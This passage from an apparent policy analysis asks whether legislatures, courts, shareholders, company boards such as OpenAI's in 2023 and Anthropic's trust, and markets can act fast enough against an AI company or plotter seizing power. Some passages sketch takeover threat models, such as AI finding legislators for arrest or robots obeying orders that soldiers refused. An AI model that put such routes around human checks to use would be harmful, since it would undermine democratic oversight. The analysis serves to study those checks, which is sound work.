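In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the judges wrote that the Assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. I find the most useful historical comparison is the German parliament that passed Hitler's Enabling Act in March 1933. It also met in an emergency and voted the same day, but the 81 Communist members were in prison or hiding, and stormtroopers filled the building.

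Yoon had to announce martial law because it gives millions of people new orders, which they can't obey without hearing them. The notice lag was therefore zero, at least from the moment he acted. Any plotter who still needs the public to obey will also have to announce the orders, with or without AI. Someone who relies on hidden loyalties, or a company that quietly builds its own force, may not have to announce anything until it is too late to vote.

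The legislators' route into the chamber looks fragile to me even with today's technology. They got in because the blockade had gaps and Yoon's people did not know where they were. The defence minister wanted to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders, and the head of military counterintelligence had to ask a senior official at the intelligence service to find them. A government that could run AI over phone records and street cameras might find 300 legislators in minutes, without relying on an official who might stall. Wi's hat and face mask would have given him little protection. Legislators could vote from home instead, as British MPs did during the pandemic in 2020, but then the plotters would only have to take down a network to stop the vote.

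The soldiers' reluctance mattered most, and it is the safeguard an automated army would lose first. Yoon told the special forces commander to break down the doors and drag the members out, but the troops did not do it. When a party spokeswoman grabbed the barrel of a rifle and asked the soldier holding it whether he was ashamed, he walked away. A robot trained to obey the president would not have walked away. Armies and their suppliers could instead train robots to refuse orders to arrest legislators, and these might refuse more reliably than conscripts. Much depends on this choice, which they have yet to make. For now people still do this work, and the Korean defence would probably hold again in a country whose soldiers feel the same way.

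The Assembly had one decree to cancel, and the constitution set out how to do it. That procedure would be little help against an AI company that was gradually becoming too powerful, because the company would issue no decree. Legislators would first have to agree that something was wrong, and then invent the remedy.

### The case for being slow

Many of the people who designed these institutions wanted them to be slow. Alexander Hamilton, defending the US Constitution in 1788, wrote that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". He argued that disagreement among legislators exposes mistakes and restrains majorities, and he wanted speed in the executive instead.

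In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman builds on the classical separation of powers, in which legislators deliberate at length and make general rules for the future, judges review past events, and the executive responds quickly to the present. He worries that as economic and social life speeds up, power shifts to whichever branch can keep up, so that legislatures give presidents and ministers wide discretion and emergency powers become routine. He thinks democratic institutions should adapt to the faster pace rather than accept rule by the executive.

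This is a serious problem for anyone who wants faster checks on AI, because the executive may be the AI holder. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) repeats the Korean judges' list of earlier presidents who abused emergency powers, which runs from 1952 to 1980. In each case a president or general used a procedure meant for acting quickly in a crisis to entrench himself, as Yoon tried to do.

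Acting quickly can also produce bad law even when nobody is plotting. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the use of force against those responsible, with one member voting against. Presidents of both parties relied on that short text for more than twenty years to use force in countries that nobody had mentioned during the debate. A frightened Congress could pass an equally bad law in the week after an AI disaster, such as one that put the most capable systems under the president's sole control.

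Slowness also helps people accept the result. Won describes a country split between two camps, and supporters of Yoon who stormed a courthouse when a judge extended his detention. Won was deeply worried about how people would react to the ruling. But the judges had spent 111 days on the case and were unanimous. Daniel Sneider, a lecturer at Stanford, said in The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* that it was important that conservative appointees had joined the decision. The presidential office lowered its flag within 20 minutes. A court that had removed Yoon over a weekend would have had a much harder time getting people to accept its ruling.

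These are good arguments, but they do not refute the premise that the channels respond too slowly. They are mostly reasons to think the slowness is worthwhile, which depends on what the holder can do in the meantime. If a company has leapt ahead lawfully and still obeys the courts, a year of argument followed by a decent law is probably better than a panicked law in a week. But careful deliberation will not help if it takes a year and a plotter is a month from becoming unstoppable.

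South Korea's constitution sets different thresholds for different steps, so its legislature could act in time against President Yoon's public decree of martial law. A bare majority could end martial law in one night, and two-thirds could suspend the president in eleven days. The slow process of deciding whether to remove him began only after that, when he could do little damage. The U.S. Congress has no such power over an AI company. To halt a single training run, it would have to pass a law, and the president would have to sign it and be willing to enforce it.

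## Shareholder votes and company boards

A company's directors could halt a training run by vote within a day, while Congress would need to pass a law. Shareholders usually need months to replace the directors, and at several leading AI companies the founders have enough votes to prevent it.

### The annual cycle

An imaginary American company sent out its proxy statement on 10 April 2026 and held its annual meeting on 20 May. The proxy statement tells shareholders what they will vote on, and most shareholders vote online or by post without attending.

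Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires a company to include certain shareholders' proposals in its proxy statement. The company must receive them at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement, so the deadline for the 2027 meeting is 11 December 2026. If the directors want to leave a proposal out, they must give the SEC their reasons at least 80 days before filing the new statement, which means by 20 January. If the board postpones the May meeting, a Delaware court can order one once thirteen months have passed since the last meeting.

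To submit a proposal, a shareholder must have owned at least $25,000 of the company's shares for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November 2026, so people who bought then can't submit a proposal until November 2027, and the first vote on one of their proposals will probably come in the spring of 2028. Earlier investors may be able to submit one sooner. By spring 2028, at METR's recently measured pace, the time horizon of the best models would have doubled about five times since the listing.

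Most shareholder proposals are only advisory. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, puts the board in charge of running the company. A company can therefore leave out a proposal that orders the board to stop training a model, so shareholders write requests instead. The SEC's rule also lets companies leave out proposals to remove a director before the end of their term, so small shareholders can't remove a director through the procedure they can afford. A request that wins a majority still has some force, because directors who ignore it may lose votes the following year.

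Shareholder requests about AI have won fairly high support compared with other proposals that management opposes. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a trade union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI. A similar request for a report at Netflix won about 43% that June.

The SEC has since made it easier for companies to leave such proposals out. In February 2025 its staff went back to judging whether an issue matters to the particular company, and gave less weight to whether it matters to society. In October its chair, Paul Atkins, suggested that advisory proposals might not be a proper subject for a shareholder vote under Delaware law. In November the staff said they would mostly stop ruling on these disputes for the season running to September 2026. A company that wanted to omit a proposal only had to tell them it had a reasonable basis, and a shareholder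 who disagreed would have to sue.

A shareholder request for a report is one of the few ways an outsider can make a company answer a question in public, so making such requests harder probably lengthens the time it takes to notice a problem. Companies complain that activists with tiny holdings use shareholder meetings for politics, and many proposals do lose badly.

### Quicker routes

Shareholders who don't want to wait for the annual meeting can try to call a special one. In Delaware, the board and anyone named in the company's charter or bylaws can call one, but shareholders have no automatic right to do so. Many large companies let shareholders call one if together they hold a minimum share of the votes, which ranges from 10% to 25%. The organisers still have to find enough holders to reach that minimum and file their documents with the SEC, and the bylaws often give the board about three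 months to hold the meeting.

Shareholders can act without a meeting by written consent. A measure passes once holders of enough votes sign a document approving it. Delaware allows this unless the company's charter forbids it, and most newly listed companies' charters do.

Some shareholders campaign for their own board candidates instead of using the proposal rule. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, began a campaign over the oil company's climate strategy. Its candidates won three of the twelve board seats at the annual meeting the following May, after 170 days. That is quick for a shareholder campaign, but it gave the firm's candidates only a quarter of the board. Their win also depended on the support of the big index funds, which own large parts of most American companies.

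Large investors can sometimes get a result without a vote. On 20 June 2017 five investors with about 40% of the votes at Uber demanded that its founder, Travis Kalanick, resign as chief executive, and he resigned that day.

These are rough times for each route, assuming that the people involved already know about the problem:

| Route | Who can start it | Time to a result | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
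| Advisory proposal | A shareholder with $2,000 to $25,000 of stock | 5 to 17 months | A request to the board |
| Contest for board seats | A shareholder who can pay for a campaign | 3 to 15 months | New directors |
| Special meeting | Whoever the charter or bylaws name | 2 to 6 months | New directors, if shareholders can remove the old ones |
| Written consent | Holders of most of the votes, where the charter allows it | A few weeks | The same |
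| Board vote | A majority of the directors | A day | A new chief executive, or an order to stop |

### Voting against the founders

All the routes in the table except the last require enough votes. In the offering that closed on 20 November, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, with one vote per share (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, a company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the warning to Class A holders that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

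The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company by Lichtenberg's figures. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company but still at least 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic can't dilute the founders' share by issuing new stock. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't revoke (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

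A special meeting would therefore only make the public lose sooner, unless the founders could not reach a majority. Any four of the seven founders decide how to vote the Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of them can agree, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so the Class A holders would decide. Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this could happen only if somebody abstained or had already left the group.

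The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. Public shareholders would then have more votes, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would also split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Shareholders would elect only about a third of the board each year, so replacing a majority would take at least two annual meetings, even if they chose every director. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove the directors of such a board early only for cause, which roughly means serious misconduct.

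Anthropic is not unusual in giving its founders extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 61% of the votes at Meta with around 13% of its shares. If he opposes a proposal, it can get at most 39%, so a proposal that gets 20% has won about half of everyone else's votes. Meta's charter also lets shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting, as long as the founder's class of shares carries most of the votes. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, he could use this to replace them within a few weeks. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google.

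Investors keep buying shares in companies with more than one class of stock, apparently including big investors who dislike the practice in principle. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years.

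Shareholders with enough votes to stop a capability jump might not want to, because they profit if their company pulls ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He reports that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. People who bought shares after reading that have little reason to complain about a capability jump. Shareholders have more reason to oppose a power grab, since an executive who escapes the law could take their property too, but they would have to recognise the power grab first.

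The founders' votes can't block a shareholder lawsuit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Holders of $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests. They would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested unless nobody of sound judgement could have approved it.

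### OpenAI's five days

The best evidence about boards comes from OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company then, and the investors, including Microsoft with about $13 billion committed, elected none of its directors. The board had six members, and four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

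Sutskever later testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that its members had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The board's legal right to oversee the company had not helped its members learn of developments much sooner.

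The directors kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to turn people against them if he heard of it. Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, they dismissed him on a video call. They wrote in a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal only just before the announcement. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over from Altman temporarily.

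Over the weekend the investors pressed for Altman's return. A planned sale of employee shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. The directors asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. A few hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

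On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in Altman's dismissal. Late on Tuesday, about four and a half days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

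Lawyers who investigated for the new board reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not made it necessary to remove him. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and did not find that worries about the safety of OpenAI's products had caused it. The episode therefore tested whether a board can remove a chief executive against the wishes of nearly everyone the company depends on, not whether a board can stop dangerous AI.

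The directors acted within a day and had the legal authority to do so. But much of OpenAI's value lay in two things the board didn't control: researchers who could quit and Microsoft's computers. Nearly all the staff also had money at stake in Altman's return. Secrecy made the dismissal possible but also helped to undo it, because nobody outside the boardroom had heard the case against him. Publishing the evidence on the Friday might not have saved the decision, but it would at least have given employees a reason to hesitate before signing.

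Singh's description of military coups fits the weekend quite well. People waited to see which side was winning, and once several hundred colleagues had signed the letter, signing was the safe choice.

If AI systems did most of the research, 700 resignations would matter much less, and a board could dismiss a chief executive and carry on. A chief executive could also ignore the staff, and might ignore the board too if the AI systems and the people guarding the computers took orders only from the chief executive. The directors would then need a court or the police to enforce their vote.

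### What OpenAI changed

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

This power applies to the AI system itself, so the committee can use it without dismissing anyone, and a committee can meet within a day. But the power concerns releases, and the fastest forecasts describe companies that keep their best models in-house. The Foundation's independence is also doubtful, since most of the same people sat on both boards when OpenAI reorganised. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure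 hindered a stock market listing.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The trust has five seats and gets this power from the single Class T share it holds. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and says the trustees own no Anthropic stock.

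The trust could act without a shareholder campaign. Its four directors could outvote the other three at a single meeting to replace the chief executive. If they refused, the trustees could replace them first. Both steps might take about a week, faster than public shareholders could act at any of these companies. But Popular AI notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can't order Anthropic to stop training a model and has to work through the directors it chooses.

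The trust hasn't always kept its board seats filled. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates its majority on the board to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, became a director. Another of the trust's directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted three directors from the trust and three others on that date, with Amodei, the chief executive, breaking ties. The trust had therefore held a majority for about a month, then lacked one for at least four. According to loops, Amodei could not have broken a tie in a vote on his own dismissal because he would have had a conflict of interest. Even so, three votes out of six would not have been enough to dismiss him.

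The trust had vacancies too. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid fighting with its management. The remaining four are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would need somebody to explain what a new training method meant, and the people best able to do that work for Anthropic.

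Under the pre-listing rules that loops describes, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. That could remove the trust's delay in learning of a sale, but it would not help with a model kept inside the company.

It is harder to say whether a decision by the trust would last. In June Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which outsiders could not read. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic published the agreement four days later with its filing. Mowshowitz reads that filing as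 allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them.

That is close to the alliance that defeated OpenAI's board. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, but Anthropic's staff have a special class of stock that lets them vote on certain limited matters. Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they join a rival, so they could not do so and keep their vote.

Outside investors would push in the same direction, though less strongly than they did at OpenAI. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and a leadership crisis that drove customers away could put some of that at risk. But Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, which would let Anthropic survive a long dispute with its investors.

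The trust would have its best chance if the founders were divided. If four of the seven thought Amodei had hidden something dangerous from the board, they could vote the Class F share against any attempt to overrule the trust, and employees would have senior people on both sides to listen to. If all seven stood behind him, the trustees could still dismiss him through the board, but the decision might not last much longer than the one at OpenAI.

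## Market reactions

In November 2026, Nvidia's directors went through much the same experience as OpenAI's had, with the added pressure of a falling share price. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train and run AI models. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, left on 12 November after admitting an affair with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The shares dropped 13% on the news, taking the week's loss to about $800 billion, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). The board publicly ruled out his return, then voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the shares opened 33% higher that morning. Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure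 from investors, employees and President Trump.

Trump took much of the credit, so nobody can say how much the share price mattered. But investors had clearly pushed toward bringing back a chief executive the board had decided to do without.

Trading involves almost no wait for a decision point, so the price can respond in minutes. The holder's conduct may take much longer to change, if it changes at all.

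### How quickly prices move

Anthropic's shares reached a record $124.17 on 4 December 2026. By 9:47 am, 17 minutes after the New York market opened, they had fallen to $114.44, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

Investors react more slowly to news they have to interpret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The model, which was free to download, came close to the best American models on reasoning tests. Nvidia's shares still rose that week. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart, and investors began to worry that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

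Investors took a week to notice R1, even though DeepSeek had released the model publicly and published a technical description of it. They would have had nothing to react to if DeepSeek had kept R1 for its own use.

The fall in Nvidia's shares had little effect on what AI companies did. Two days later Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would still spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the long term, and in April Meta raised its spending plan for the year. By the summer Nvidia's shares had more than recovered.

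### From a lower price to different conduct

When a share price falls, the company loses no cash, because investors mostly trade with each other. The company is affected only when it needs to sell new shares. If a company with a billion shares wants to raise $10 billion at $100 a share, it sells 100 million new ones, or 9.1% of the enlarged company. At $80 a share, it has to sell 125 million, or 11.1%, so the existing owners give up two more percentage points of the company for the same money. That is unwelcome, but few executives would abandon an important project over it.

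Lenders have more direct power over a company. When a loan falls due, the company must repay it or borrow again at whatever rate lenders now demand. Many loan agreements also set conditions, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings, and a company that breaks them may have to repay early. But lenders usually check these conditions only once a quarter, and a company that has sold a ten-year fixed-rate bond pays the same interest until it matures, even if investors come to dislike its conduct.

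Executives take much of their pay in shares, so a fall in the share price reduces their wealth the same day. This gives them a reason to avoid scandals, and also to want a capability jump if it would raise the price.

Directors may also respond to a fall in the share price, but only if they can overrule the chief executive. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the company is a good test of whether investors can influence a chief executive they can't remove. On 26 October 2022 Meta said that its costs would keep rising in 2023. The shares fell about 25% the next day, to roughly a quarter of their 2021 peak. On 9 November Meta cut 11,000 jobs, 13% of its staff.

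Meta responded in two weeks, faster than any shareholder vote could have. But its shares had already been falling for more than a year, and Zuckerberg kept the project that investors disliked most. Meta's virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023.

### When lenders can stop lending

The most dramatic market reactions have come from people who were supplying money and could refuse to go on.

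Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise money by selling shares. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of all deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by Friday, when regulators closed the bank.

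Market pressure can take weeks to change a government's policy. On 23 September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how he would pay for them. The pound hit a record low against the dollar the following Monday, and the interest rate on the government's 30-year bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. Pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds had to sell some to raise cash, which pushed rates up further until the Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September. The government dropped one tax cut on 3 October. The prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, and three days later his successor cancelled nearly all the remaining tax cuts. Truss resigned on 20 October.

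Truss's own members of parliament, not investors, removed her more than two years before the next general election was due. The bond market's reaction gave them an urgent reason to act, and the parliamentary system allowed them to replace her.

Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country on 2 April 2025. American shares lost about 12% in four trading days. Investors usually buy US government bonds when shares fall, but this time they sold bonds too, and the interest rate on ten-year bonds rose by about half a percentage point in less than a week. On 9 April Trump paused most of the higher tariffs for 90 days and said he had been watching the bond market. But he kept a 10% tariff on most countries and raised the one on China.

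| Case | Price or funding shock | What changed | Time from announcement to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | $42 billion of withdrawals in a day | Regulators closed the bank | Under 2 days |
| US tariffs, 2025 | Shares down 12%; borrowing costs up half a point | Partial pause | 7 days |
| Meta's costs, 2022 | Shares down about 25% in a day | 11,000 job cuts | 14 days |
| British tax cuts, 2022 | Borrowing costs up more than a point | Nearly all cancelled | 24 days |
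| Nvidia after DeepSeek, 2025 | Shares down 17% in a day | AI spending kept rising | No change |

The bank needed its depositors to leave their money in place every day, and the US and British governments constantly sell new bonds to replace old ones. Nvidia, by contrast, was earning far more than it spent, so it could wait for investors to change their minds.

Pressure from investors can stop an AI holder's jump only if the money the company already has runs out before the window closes. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion before its listing, and the listing raised at least $81 billion more. If it spent $15 billion a month and earned nothing, that would last 14 months, longer than either of the windows that Davidson and Houlden modelled. A company whose AI was rapidly improving would probably earn a lot in the meantime.

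Companies that are still building data centres are more exposed to market reactions. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from the scale of AI spending by large US technology firms that these firms expect very high economic growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the growth came late, some of them would need new funding to continue, and lenders could refuse. But a refusal, like a local vote against a data centre, would not affect chips already in use.

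### What investors punish

In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, Google's chatbot, contained a mistake about a space telescope. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 8% in a day, a loss of about $100 billion. The mistake harmed nobody, but investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. They had a similar worry about Nvidia in 2025. In both cases investors were pricing expected profit, as most of them are paid to do.

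Market reactions do sometimes penalise harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in two weeks, and within days of the crash the company promised to release future updates in stages. But the victims were CrowdStrike's own customers, who could sue or leave. Investors have much less reason to sell a company's shares when it harms people who can do neither.

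Share prices give a developer almost no incentive to avoid a risk of human extinction. Suppose a model raises its developer's expected profits by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Investors who care only about money would value every company about 1% lower, since no company would pay dividends if everyone died. The developer's own shares would still rise by about 9%.

The best evidence on how investors react to AI progress comes from bonds. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds because their payments do not depend on any AI company's profits. If investors expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. Rates also rise if investors expect AI to kill them, because saving becomes pointless. Uncertainty lowers rates, because nervous people save more.

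In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi compare bond yields (the interest rates investors accept) before and after 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. To test whether chance could easily explain the result, they repeat the comparison with release dates shuffled within each year.

Bond yields fell around the AI model releases. For some bonds the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point, and it lasted about six weeks. It began before the releases, possibly because some outsiders already had access to the models. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and found that the drop was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

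This is hard to interpret. In the simplest economic model, the average release lowered either expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. It seems odd that good news about AI progress would do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI's profits go to rich people who save most of what they earn, and conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

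The pattern may also depend on which models a study counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical open release. With open and closed models combined, the total effect was much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero.

Even if the original result holds, it gives little reason to expect investors to restrain AI companies. In the 2025 version of the paper, yields on corporate bonds fell along with those on government bonds. Lower yields make borrowing cheaper, so a release that brought powerful AI closer would, if anything, have made it slightly easier to finance a new data centre.

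### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's listing looks like a direct test of whether investors care about safety. On 18 November 2026 the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many prominent people, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic priced its shares the same day. Katz (2026), in *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*, reports that the price was above the company's expected range.

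Trading began the next morning at $111.50, 34% above the offer price according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, even as the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November, below their $83 IPO price, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause that day. The shares gained 11% three days later, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that chip makers and the wider market also rose. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*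 (2026) reports a further gain of about 16% on 30 November.

| Date | Price | Change from the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first close | just over $97 | +17% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | +46% |

Anyone who bought at $83 and ignored the statement had done very well by early December. But this case is weak evidence about whether safety warnings affect share prices. Investors learned little from the statement, since Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus about the dangers of its own research. Bankers had also spent weeks collecting orders before the price was set. And a drop of 2% or 3% caused by the statement could easily go unnoticed in a stock that can move 10% in a day. To detect an effect that small, a researcher would need to compare price movements after many such statements,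 about many companies, with those on ordinary days.

The gain on 30 November has the same problem. That day Amodei proposed federal rules that would include limits on how quickly companies can develop the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026). Investors may have liked rules that would also bind rivals, thought Congress would never pass them, or not thought about the essay at all. But they did not obviously punish him for suggesting that his company should go slower.

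Investors now have less influence over Anthropic than they had on 18 November. The company would have raised less money if they had refused to pay $83 then, but a fall in the price now would mostly hurt shareholders. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, according to 钛媒体, and funds that track the index will have to buy the shares regardless of their managers' views of the company. Selling in protest also has little effect on the founders, who keep most of the votes at any share price.

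### Customers who leave

Customers can withhold money from a company without owning its shares. In February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because of Greg Brockman's donation to a pro-Trump group. The campaign grew much larger after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. The government had cut off Anthropic hours earlier for demanding limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

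The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Downloads of Claude rose by about 50% that day, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On 2 March Altman said that OpenAI would change the contract to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, and admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

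OpenAI changed its conduct within three days, which is very quick for a company, but the departing customers may not have been the cause. Its employees were among the critics, and it depends on them more than on any group of subscribers.

The lost revenue was probably small. The organisers claimed about 1.5 million participants in early March, including people who had only signed a pledge or shared a post. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year and about 3% of its 50 million or so paying subscribers. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment on the day it signed the Pentagon deal. The jump in deletions also covers only one day, and some of the people who deleted the app may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser or come back later.

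Many of those who left went to Claude, whose maker is also trying to build the most capable AI it can. A boycott like this gives companies a reason to look better than their rivals on an issue that customers can see, but it does nothing to slow the industry as a whole. Customers also can't boycott a model that no one outside the company is using.

### Holders with no share price

OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Stan. Until then, investors price its shares only when it raises money or lets employees sell theirs, which can be months apart. Investors still have influence in a crisis, as they did during the five days in 2023 when Altman was out as chief executive. But outsiders have no shares to sell, and a private company doesn't have to publish the regular accounts they would need to spot problems.

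Although governments borrow in public markets, bond investors are unlikely to check a military AI programme because they judge a government's finances as a whole. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so a $50 billion programme would be less than 1% of its spending, too little to move interest rates much even if everyone knew about it. Truss and Trump got into trouble because they had publicly announced policies that affected the entire economy at once.

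A government can also close the market. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its main share index fell by a third that day. The central bank shut the stock exchange to share trading for nearly a month and restricted people from moving money abroad. In June Russia defaulted on its foreign debt for the first time in about a century, but the war continued. Oil and gas exports kept money coming in, so the government could do without foreign lenders. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position.

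## Treaty reviews and faster treaty procedures

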